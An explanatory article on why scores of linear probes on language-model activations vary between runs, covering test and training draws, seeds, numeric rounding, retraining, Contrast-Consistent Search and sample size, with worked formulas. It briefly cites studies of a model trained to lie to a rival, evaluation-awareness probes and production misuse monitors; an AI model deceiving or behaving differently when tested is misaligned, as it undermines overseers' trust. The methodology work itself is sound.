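# Run-to-run variance in probing experiments, and how training examples and repeated runs reduce it

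## What is a probing experiment, and what counts as repeating it?

A probing experiment tests whether a language model's internal computations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true. The model processes text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) that pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the activation at that layer and position. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation as input and outputs a label such as "true" or "false". The experimenter trains the probe on labelled examples without changing the language model, then tests it on examples not used in training.

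Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the first linear probes in 2016, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Probes are now used in practice as well as in research. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway.

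Repeating a probing experiment with different examples or a different random seed usually gives a somewhat different score. Run-to-run variance is the variance of the score across such repetitions, and its size depends on what changes between them.

### One experiment from start to finish

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The simplest of their nine tasks uses 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They trained on 1,116 of the sentences and set aside the other 478 for testing.

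They gave each sentence to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and recorded the activation at the final token, here the full stop. Each token in this kind of model can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the activation at the final token can reflect the whole sentence. That activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. They trained a separate probe for every layer, but one layer is enough for this example.

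After subtracting the average training activation from every vector, they fitted a logistic regression. For an activation x, the probe gives the probability that the sentence is true as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where w is a vector of 4,096 weights, and w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, p is above 0.5 and the probe answers "true". In its usual form, training looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

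loss = average over training sentences of [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. The first part, the cross-entropy, is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The second part, the L2 penalty, is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ that the experimenter picks beforehand.

The penalty affects whether repeated fits reach the same w. With 4,096 weights and only 1,116 sentences, many choices of w will normally classify every training sentence correctly. Doubling such a w lowers the cross-entropy further, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum. With the penalty, exactly one w minimises the loss, whatever the starting weights. Poulis and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of Adam, a standard stepwise optimiser, with a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks the weights during training and serves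 as the penalty. A fixed number of steps can stop short of the best w, and then the result may depend on the starting weights.

Other experimenters choose different penalty strengths. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fixed the penalty at 0.001 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Jayabahu (2026) set C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, to 1 in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

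Finally, the experimenter tests the probe by having it label the 478 held-out sentences and counting the correct labels. If 450 were correct (an invented figure), the accuracy would be 94.1%, and one more or one fewer correct label would change it by 0.21 points.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test questions on which the probe's answer matches the label. It depends on a threshold, usually p = 0.5, above which the answer counts as "true". Poulis and colleagues instead reported the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half.

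Suppose a probe gives three true sentences the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented numbers again). With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises that to five of six, or 83%. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true sentence has the higher score, here eight of nine.

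An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing yields about 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues scored almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, because they ranked the false sentences above the true ones.

Neither measure has a fixed meaning on its own. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the full input. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights as a baseline. Four types of truth probe fitted to it reached AUROCs of 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50, compared with 1.0 for all four on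 the trained model. The gap between 0.58 and 1.0 is clear without statistics, but judging whether 0.58 differs meaningfully from 0.50 requires knowing how much such scores vary between runs.

Researchers often use such scores to rank and choose layers, models and probe types. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) selected the five layers with the best average AUROC for the next round of tuning, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four probe types by accuracy. When the candidates score only a few points apart, drawing a different set of questions could change their ranking.

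### Runs, seeds and draws

A run is one complete pass through the experiment, which consists of drawing the training and test questions, fitting the probe and scoring it. The pool is the finite set of labelled questions that every run draws from. In the example, it is the 1,594 city sentences. The training draw and the test draw are the questions selected for training and for testing in one run. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It fixes the random choices in a run, which may include the split, the probe's starting weights and the order of the training data.

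Runs with different seeds use overlapping data. If two runs each pick 1,116 of the 1,594 sentences at random for training and test on the other 478, they will share about 781 training sentences and 143 test sentences on average.

The seed can still affect a conclusion. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on copies of a small language model, OLMo-2 1B, saved at successive points in its training, and recorded when each property first became decodable. Moral meaning that depends on how a sentence's words combine became decodable at step 5,000 on average over four seeds, just before grammar at step 6,000. But individual seeds ranged from 4,000 to 7,000, so someone who used only one seed might have reported the opposite order.

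### Variance, standard deviation and standard error

For example, five runs might have accuracies of 91, 93, 94, 95 and 97% (invented numbers), with a mean of 94%. Their distances from the mean are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and the squares of these distances add up to 20. Dividing 20 by 4, one fewer than the number of runs, gives a variance of 5. The standard deviation, or spread, is the square root of the variance, 2.2 points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, 2.2 / √5 = 1.0 point.

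The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, so a sixth run could easily score 92 or 96. The standard error is the typical distance between the mean of these five runs and the mean of a very large number of runs of the same kind. Twenty runs with the same spread would have a standard error of 0.5, but their standard deviation would still be 2.2. Runs of the same kind share the same pool, since runs on another pool could have a different long-run mean.

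Some researchers divide by the number of runs rather than by one less, which gives the "population" standard deviation. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, does this with three runs. With that many runs, the population formula gives a spread 18% smaller than the formula above does from the same scores.

### What a repetition may hold fixed or change

The narrowest way to repeat a probing experiment is to refit the probe on stored activations with the same seed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, did this for 864 probes and got the same accuracy, to the last digit, in all 7,776 evaluations. This checks the software but, as Khatri points out, doesn't show how much a probe would change under a different seed.

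A slightly broader repetition also extracts the activations again. Graphics processors round their sums differently depending on how many texts they process at once (the batch size) and on the precision of the number format, so the same sentence can yield slightly different activations. Khatri trained probes under one configuration and tested them under others, and for activations taken at the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points.

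Runs can also differ in their starting weights and their training draw, which papers do not always keep apart. Bao and colleagues average over "three trials" throughout, but the phrase covers two procedures. When they test whether probes carry over to negated sentences, the trials differ in the probe's starting weights and in an internal split used to calibrate one type of probe, while the training data stay the same. When they test sentences joined by "and" or "or", the training split changes too. Trials of the first kind cannot show how results vary with the training draw. Logistic regression has a single best w, so its error bar in those trials should be tiny even if other training sentences would give a different result.

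*From Seeds to Semantics* specifies that each replicate has a new training subset, new starting weights and a new data order, while the validation and test sets stay the same. The spread across replicates therefore combines variation from the training sample with variation from the starting weights and data order, but excludes variation from which test examples were drawn.

The prompt can change as well. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple factual sentences, with and without "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and "Answer:" after it, and found that the two prompts gave weight vectors nearly at right angles to each other. When the prompt changes, the experimenter can either refit the probe for each prompt or keep one probe throughout. Jayabahu did both, in a game where a model should tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and lie about it to a rival. Jayabahu trained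 the probes on the ally conversations and tested whether they could recover the true bit in the rival ones. Across 14 wordings of the instructions, refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Both procedures repeat the experiment with another prompt, but an experimenter who saw only the refitted scores could easily mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

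The widest form of repetition retrains the language model. Using three seeds, Jayabahu repeated the reinforcement learning that taught a Gemma model to play the game, and reports an AUROC of 0.006 ± 0.005 for the ally-trained probe on rival conversations. The ± is the standard deviation over the three trained models, and the paper warns that it is not a confidence interval, which is a range built to contain the true average with a stated frequency. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) separates the effect of retraining the model from that of refitting only the probe, for models trained on the board game Othello and variants of it. The probe's score had a standard deviation of at most 0.004 across retrained models, and refitting the probe alone changed the score by at most 0.0007 in the cases tested.

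Outside probing, the amount of variation can depend heavily on which step is repeated. *Projected Distillation* (2026), which studies language models that solve mathematics problems, reports scores of 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 for three models trained with different seeds. Sampling new answers from one fixed model typically changed its score by about 0.006. Probes may not behave the same way, but the example shows that "we used several seeds" is an incomplete description unless it also says which step was repeated.

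Researchers can also vary the seed to select a better probe, which does not count as repeating the experiment. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many different starting weights and used the high variance among them to find better ones. This is a sensible way to build a monitor, but the best probe's score does not indicate how well a probe trained from another seed will perform.

A figure such as "94 ± 2" can thus reflect variation from hardware rounding, from the random draw of training examples, or from the training of the language model, and readers can interpret it only if the author names the source. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks authors to state which factors of variability their error bars capture and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reproduces the checklist that contains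 this request. Papers on truth probes use both measures. The shaded bands in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) are standard deviations over three seeds, whereas the error bars of Bao and colleagues are standard errors over three trials. With three runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by 1.73, so the same spread would look 42% smaller in Bao and colleagues' plots.

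## Why do two runs of the same experiment disagree?

Two runs of a probing experiment can differ in the test examples drawn, the training examples drawn, the optimiser's random choices, how the activations are extracted, and how the language model was pretrained. Each contributes to the run-to-run variance, but in very different amounts.

### Splitting the variance by source

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides a variance into parts. With S for the score and D for the training draw, it reads

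Var(S) = Var(E[S | D]) + E[Var(S | D)]

E[S | D] is the average score of all runs that share the training draw D, so Var(E[S | D]) measures how much that average varies between training draws. Var(S | D) is the variance among runs with the same training draw, and E[Var(S | D)] is the average of that variance over training draws.

Suppose there are only two possible training draws, both equally likely (all numbers here are invented). One produces a probe that would answer 72% of all possible questions correctly, and the other produces one that would answer 78%. Each run tests its probe on 200 fresh questions. The two accuracies are each 3 points from their mean of 75%, so the training draw contributes a variance of 9. The choice of questions contributes about 9.3, by the formula in the next subsection. These variances add to 18.3, so single runs have a spread of 4.3 points, which is less than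 the sum of the two separate spreads, 3.0 and 3.1.

Applying the law repeatedly separates all five sources:

Var(S) = V_model + V_extraction + V_training + V_optimiser + V_test

To compute V_training, for example, we fix the language model and its activations, average the score over optimiser seeds and test draws for each training draw, and take the variance of those averages. V_training is the mean of this variance over models and extractions. If two sources interact, the interaction goes into the term further to the right in the formula. For example, if the optimiser's seed matters only for some training draws, that effect goes into V_optimiser. The law doesn't require the sources to be independent, so it still applies when the test draw depends on the training draw, as it does here because a question in the training set cannot also be in the test set.

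Since variances add, the largest source tends to dominate the total. A source with a third of the largest source's spread has a ninth of its variance, so including it raises the total spread by only about 5%.

### The test draw

Suppose a probe would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly. Give each test question a 1 if the probe answers correctly and a 0 if it doesn't. For one random question, this number has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average over n independent questions has a variance n times smaller, so

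spread from the test draw = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 75% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. If two runs test the same probe on separate sets of 200 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.3 points (3.1 × √2), so a 5-point gap is unremarkable.

| True accuracy | 100 questions | 200 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
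|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

*Spread from the test draw, in percentage points, calculated from the formula.*

Halving the spread in accuracy between runs takes four times as many questions. The spread is widest at 50% accuracy and narrows towards 100%, so a probe that gets almost everything right will look stable across runs for that reason alone.

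The formula holds for any mix of easy and hard questions, provided that the experimenter draws them at random and that they are independent. Truth datasets often contain both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe's errors on the two can be related. If the question's wording raises the probe's score for both answers, the probe will accept both and be correct on only one. The correct and mistaken judgments partly cancel, so the true spread is smaller than the formula gives. If the probe instead confuses the two answers, it gets both wrong, and the true spread is larger.

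### The training draw

Training on a different set of questions gives the probe different weights, and so a different true accuracy. This part of the variance shrinks as the training set grows. Measuring it separately requires scoring every probe on the same test set. Cross-validation, a common procedure, doesn't do this because it changes the training and test questions together.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used cross-validation on 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They split the questions into five folds, trained a logistic regression on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each fold had been the test set. The average AUROC ranged from 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04 across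 folds. Any two training sets share three quarters of their questions, but the test sets, of about 163 questions each, share none. Much of the variation across folds therefore probably comes from which questions are in the test set.

The training draw can have a much larger effect when the test questions come from another dataset. Cho and colleagues also repeated their classification experiments with three seeds, which set the splits and the folds. They report a standard deviation in AUROC below 0.02 for 10 of the 11 models, but about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. Three runs with AUROCs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would have a standard deviation of 0.20. With a spread that large, a probe might appear to transfer fairly well in one run and to rank the answers backwards in the next.

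Cho and colleagues suggest a mismatch between dataset and model as a possible cause. Another of their results suggests a more specific explanation, which they did not test. The directions that separate right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA and in HaluEval, a dataset about hallucinations, were almost perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08). Training on one dataset determines the probe's direction well enough for that dataset, but the probe's small component along the other dataset's direction may be almost random. A slightly different training sample could then flip the sign of that component, which would move the AUROC on the other dataset from one side of 0.5 to the other.

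Poor transfer can be consistent across seeds. For the six models whose transfer results the paper lists by dataset, the standard deviation across seeds never exceeded 0.031. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA and tested it on HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.237 ± 0.003, which is well below chance and varied little between seeds.

### Starting weights and data order

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights, as noted above. To see why, suppose that two different weight vectors, a and b, both had the lowest possible loss, and consider the point halfway between them. The cross-entropy is convex, which means that its value at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at a and b. The penalty is strictly lower there than average, because

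‖(a + b)/2‖² = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2 − ‖a − b‖²/4

The total loss at the midpoint would then be at least λ‖a − b‖²/4 lower than at a or b, which contradicts the assumption that both minimise it. So if the optimiser runs to convergence, every seed gives the same probe on the same data, apart from tiny differences due to the solver's stopping tolerance, and V_optimiser is practically zero.

Stopping early can make the result depend on the seed again, as can the fixed number of steps that Poulis and colleagues used. Khatri, for instance, fitted logistic regressions on random batches of 256 examples and stopped once the validation loss had not improved for ten passes through the data.

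A neural network with a hidden layer has many minima, if only because exchanging two hidden units changes the weights without changing the output. The resulting spread between runs can still be very small. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on move sequences from the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They repeated the probing experiment with 100 seeds, for linear probes and for probes with one hidden layer. The standard deviation of the error rate was between 0.03 and 0.10 percentage points in every layer of the model.

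The random variation was small enough that the main comparison, between linear and neural network probes, was clear. At the third layer of the model trained on synthetic games, the linear probe had an error rate of 20.4% and the neural network probe 4.8%. But some differences between neighbouring layers were only 0.1 points, no larger than the random variation.

Li and colleagues don't specify what the seed changed. If it changed the test draw, the test set would need about 450,000 independent squares for the binomial formula to give the linear probe's spread at layer 4, which was 0.06 points at an error rate of 20.6%. That is conceivable, since every board has 64 squares and every game has many positions. If the split stayed fixed, the spread reflects only the optimiser's randomness. Either way, the figures come from a small board-game model from 2022, and a truth probe with 200 test questions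 will be much less stable.

More recent results from production probes show a larger effect. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their Gemini probes from 100 seeds and compared the seed with the lowest validation loss to the median seed. Choosing the best seed reduced test loss by 0.008 on average across probe architectures, but the median reduction was only 0.003, so a few architectures must have gained much more than the rest. For comparison, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025 at its median seed. They concluded that architecture mattered more than the seed, but that single seeds "can vary substantially".

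### Contrast-Consistent Search, a probe with several solutions

Starting weights matter most when the training objective has several quite different solutions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the best-known example among truth probes, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. For each question, the experimenter writes one statement ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and extracts an activation for each. They then normalise the two groups of activations separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the probe can't simply detect which word the statement ends with.

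If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two statements, the loss for one question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The expression in brackets is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The term with the minimum penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to both.

In CCS, a probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero. Reversing the sign of its weights turns each probability p into 1 − p, so the reversed probe labels every statement wrongly but also has a loss of zero. Halfway between the two sets of weights, all weights are zero, both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. Penalised logistic regression has only one best solution, because the midpoint between two equally good ones would be better than either. In CCS the midpoint is worse, so the loss has separate valleys,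 and the starting weights determine which one the optimiser reaches.

Some of the loss's local minima may have nothing to do with truth, because a feature that belongs to exactly one statement in every pair can satisfy the loss just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalisation removes the most salient difference between the statements, which is their wording, but the next most salient difference may not be the model's knowledge.

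The reversal alone could make accuracy vary widely between runs. If half of all runs scored 90% and the other half were reversed and scored 10%, the standard deviation would be about 40 points. Experimenters prevent this by swapping all the answers of any probe that scores below 50%, which requires using the test labels once.

The 2023 post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports the most detailed experiments on how much CCS probes vary once the experimenter has fixed their sign. It ran CCS with ten seeds on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and on GPT-J, a general text model, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

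Where CCS was accurate, probes from different seeds pointed in roughly the same direction. The author considers even a cosine similarity of 0.4 high in spaces of 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03. But a cosine similarity of 0.4 is an angle of 66 degrees, so the weights can still differ a good deal between seeds.

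Very different weights can also achieve almost the same accuracy. The author ran CCS 20 times in succession, with each new direction at right angles to all previous ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. For a probe trained on all datasets together on UnifiedQA, removing the original CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Even untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets, after swapping answers where necessary. Therefore, stable accuracy is weak evidence that CCS finds the same probe in each run.

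EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began work on a more robust successor to CCS in 2023, describes the original method less favourably. It calls the results "highly variable across different runs, datasets, and models" and adds that it may take many trials to find a good probe. Neither EleutherAI nor the post reports the standard deviation in accuracy across starting weights. In 2026, Cho and colleagues found AUROCs for CCS of 0.54 on GPT-2, 0.80 on Qwen2-7B and 0.85 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.80, 0.94 and 0.92 for probes trained with labels. These figures show how much CCS varies between models, but they don't measure how much it varies with the seed.

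The lack of labels alone doesn't cause the instability. EleutherAI also examined a method that subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in every pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction is the leading eigenvector of a matrix, and a standard algorithm can compute it exactly. Apart from its sign, it is the same in every run unless another direction ties with it. EleutherAI's extension, VINC-S, adds terms to the matrix and has a single best solution in the same sense, but the extra terms barely improved the probes. On models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to make systematic errors, the best versions of VINC-S had an average AUROC of 0.648 across layers, compared with 0.611 for the simpler eigenvector method and 0.63 for a probe based on the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements.

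### Extracting the activations again

Rounding differences in the activations usually account for very little of the variance. Khatri measured them on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. One number format caused Gemma's activations to overflow, and excluding those results left 768 probes. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 and tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in two or three number formats.

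For probes that read the last token of the prompt, rounding left accuracy unchanged in 74% of 1,392 comparisons. The average change was 0.04 percentage points and the largest was 0.47. Rounding changed 0.076% of individual predictions. By the binomial formula, testing a probe with 80% accuracy on new samples of 1,066 film reviews, the size of Khatri's test set, would give a standard deviation of 1.2 points, far more than the usual effect of rounding.

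Rounding differences matter more when the probe reads text that the model has generated. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, changing the batch size alone led to a different token at position 20 for a quarter of the examples. Across all configurations, 12.9% of the verdicts at position 20 flipped when the generated text had diverged, compared with 0.15% when the tokens matched. The main cause of the flips was therefore the different text, not rounding in the activations. In float32, a more precise format, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts.

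Accuracy reflects only part of the disagreement between runs. At position 20, 2.8% of all verdicts flipped, but accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 points, because roughly as many verdicts became right as became wrong. Checking whether two runs agree on particular questions requires comparing their answers one by one.

Since Khatri used only one training seed, there is no measured seed variation to compare with the 0.47 points.

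### Retraining the language model

Most probing studies use one published copy of a language model, so they cannot measure V_model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made this measurement possible for small models. It added nine pretraining runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. The five sizes range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each now has ten versions, which differ in their starting weights and in how the training documents were combined into batches.

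The probes covered seven language tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and read a weighted mixture of all layers. Their scores followed similar paths across seeds, starting to improve around step 1,000 of pretraining and mostly levelling off by step 10,000 of 143,000. The paper shows the spread between seeds as shaded bands in a plot and gives no numbers for it, but concludes that the representations remain similar.

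The models' own answers agreed much less. On multiple-choice questions, versions of the same size usually had similar accuracy, but their individual answers had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Retraining the model therefore changes which questions it answers correctly, so a probe that predicts correctness gets different labels as well as different inputs.

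Training runs occasionally go wrong. Two of the ten versions with 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. A random choice of three of those ten versions would include neither failed run 47% of the time, so a standard deviation over three seeds can easily miss such a failure.

In image models, sensitivity to the pretraining seed can depend heavily on how the model was trained, although this may not hold for language models. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) pretrained image models with three seeds per method and trained classifiers on their frozen representations. One type of classifier had an accuracy of 51.5% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points when the pretraining method was I-JEPA. The standard deviation was 0.2 points when the method was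 MAE.

The effect of a model's seeds can also depend on the test dataset. *MultiContrievers* (2024) compared text-retrieval models that differed only in the seeds for pretraining and for the order of the fine-tuning data. Their scores varied widely, and the best model on one dataset was often not the best on another. If probes behave similarly, we cannot treat V_model as a fixed bonus or penalty to a model's score on every dataset.

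### Why some papers report almost no variance

The same probe can have very different error bars, depending on what the experimenter kept fixed. Suppose a probe has 75% accuracy on 200 questions, so that redrawing the test questions gives a spread of 3.1 points. Suppose also that redrawing the training examples gives a spread of 2 points and changing the starting weights gives 0.1 (both figures are invented). An experimenter who redraws everything will report a spread of 3.7 points, one who keeps the test set fixed will report 2.0, and one who changes only the starting weights will report 0.1. All three would be correct, but the last figure does not measure how much the score would change with other questions.

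In Cho and colleagues' results, probes that read five dimensions of the activations had scores with a standard deviation of 0.011 to 0.026 across TruthfulQA folds, but only 0.00005 to 0.002 across seeds, for the six models with both figures. The two procedures differed slightly, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that each seed's score is an average over all five folds, so every question is tested exactly once whatever the seed, and the set of test questions doesn't vary. The standard deviation of 0.00005 is so small that the seed may not have changed the folds much in that case. Seeds do not always have so little effect. On CommonsenseQA, another question set, the standard deviation across seeds was as high as 0.038.

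When a logistic regression is tested on a few hundred questions from its own dataset, the draw of test questions usually causes the most variation, although the draw of training examples can cause more when those examples are scarce. With a very large test set and plenty of training data, as in the Othello experiments, little variation of any kind remains. Starting weights matter mainly for neural-network probes and for methods such as CCS. When a probe is applied to another dataset, the training draw can cause more variation than any other source. When a probe reads generated text, the text itself is also a source of variation.

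V_model matters if the claim is about how a kind of language model works, not just about one set of weights. Hardly anyone has measured it for large language models, because each additional seed requires another expensive pretraining run.

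## How does the number of training examples change the spread?

With more training examples, the probe's weights vary less between runs and its score usually rises. Both effects are easiest to calculate for the difference-of-means probe, whose weights are the average activation of the true training statements minus the average of the false ones. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed 480 such probes, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, to distinguish test situations from deployment.

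### The difference-of-means probe

Suppose activations have d dimensions and, within each class, each coordinate is independently and normally distributed around the class mean with variance s². The two class means are a distance D apart (harder questions would have a smaller D), and the training set has n examples per class.

The average of n examples has variance s²/n in each coordinate, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2s²/n. Adding this up over all coordinates gives the expected squared distance between the estimated difference w and the true difference δ:

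expected squared error = 2s²d/n

It falls in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as in a theorem about concept activation vectors, a related kind of probe.

To get the accuracy, consider the scores w·x of new activations. In each class they have a standard deviation of s‖w‖, and the class averages are w·δ apart. With the threshold halfway between them, the probe answers correctly with probability

accuracy = Φ(w·δ / (2s‖w‖))

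where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The error in w has mean zero, so w·δ is D² on average. But the error makes w longer. In high dimensions it is almost perpendicular to δ, so by Pythagoras ‖w‖² is about D² + 2s²d/n. Therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ( (D/2s) / √(1 + 2s²d/(nD²)) )

For d = 4,096 and D = 4s, the expression under the root is 1 + 512/n. With 100 examples per class, the accuracy is Φ(2/√6.12) = Φ(0.81), or 79%. With 1,000, it is Φ(1.63), or 95%. As n grows, the accuracy approaches Φ(2), or 97.7%.

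| Examples per class | Average accuracy | Angle between the directions of two runs | Spread from the training draw | Total spread with 200 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 89° | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 79% | 81° | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 49° | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 18° | 0.01 | 1.1 |

*Calculated for d = 4,096 and D = 4s. Spreads are in percentage points, and those from the training draw are first-order approximations.*

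Going from 100 to 1,000 examples per class nearly halves the total spread, from 3.0 to 1.6 points. The spread shrinks mainly because average accuracy rises from 79% to 95%, and the binomial spread from the test draw is narrower near 100%. Very little of the reduction comes from more stable weights.

A probe's direction varies far more between runs than its accuracy does. The cosine similarity between the directions of two runs is about 1 / (1 + 2s²d/(nD²)), which is 0.16 at 100 examples per class. The two directions are then almost at right angles, but the probes' true accuracies typically differ by only about one point. Each run's direction is the same true difference plus an error, and the errors of different runs point in unrelated directions. The length of the error varies by only about 1% between runs because it combines the errors in 4,096 coordinates, so every run loses about the same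 amount of accuracy.

As with CCS, stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the direction is stable. This matters when comparing directions between layers or adding one to a model's activations. In this example, directions from different runs need about 4,600 training examples per class to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9.

### Why real spreads can be larger

The calculation assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose instead that one direction, perpendicular to δ, has a standard deviation of 10s. This direction accounts for only 2.4% of the total variance, but with 100 examples per class, the two training averages will typically differ along it by about 1.4s by chance. The probe uses this chance difference to separate true from false, so large, irrelevant variations along the direction enter its score at test time. Accuracy is still 79% in a run where the chance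 difference is zero, but the median run scores 72%, and half of all runs fall between 66% and 77%. The spread from the training draw is now several points, compared with 0.7 points when all directions vary equally.

Logistic regression can learn to give such a direction less weight, given enough examples. Difference-of-means probes cannot, unless the experimenter rescales the activations first.

Uneven noise might also help explain the transfer results of Cho and colleagues, where AUROCs on another dataset had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across seeds for two models. If all 4,096 directions were equally noisy, a run's error would have a component of only about 1/64 of its length along the direction that matters for the other dataset. With a gap of 4s there too, that would move the AUROC about 0.02 away from 0.50. A spread of 0.20 would require the noise to be concentrated in about 30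 directions.

Spurious features have a similar effect. Say half of all statements contain a negation, whether they are true or false. In a draw of 100 true and 100 false statements, the difference between the two classes' shares of negated statements has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The probe will then partly learn the negation direction, with a sign that changes from run to run. More examples reduce this chance imbalance, but not the effect of a feature that is correlated with truth in the whole pool, which every run will learn in the same way.

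The threshold can also be wrong. If the experimenter places it halfway between the average training scores, sampling error moves it by only 1/√(2n) of the scores' standard deviation, or 0.07 at n = 100, which is harmless. A change in the questions can cause a much larger error. If all test scores shift by one standard deviation, the limiting accuracy drops from 97.7% to 92.0%, while the AUROC stays the same.

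### Fewer examples than dimensions

Many probing experiments have fewer training examples than dimensions. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues, for example, had 1,116 training sentences and 4,096 weights. Barring coincidences such as duplicate points, a linear classifier can then fit any assignment of labels to the training examples, including a random one, so a perfect score on the training set is no evidence that the probe has found anything. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that random labels are more likely than not to be linearly separable until the number of examples reaches twice the number of weights, here 8,192. Labels that are related to the activations remain separable at larger numbers of examples.

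Many weight vectors fit separable data, and some methods of choosing among them give very unstable results when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

The theory is clearest for linear regression, which fits numerical labels by least squares. With fewer examples (n) than dimensions (d), infinitely many solutions fit the training data exactly, and a common choice is the one with the smallest weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, points out that this solution is also the limit of ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) as the penalty goes to zero. As n approaches d, there are fewer exact solutions, and even the smallest needs increasingly large weights to fit the noise in the labels. Once n is well above d, an exact fit is no longer possible and the noise averages out.

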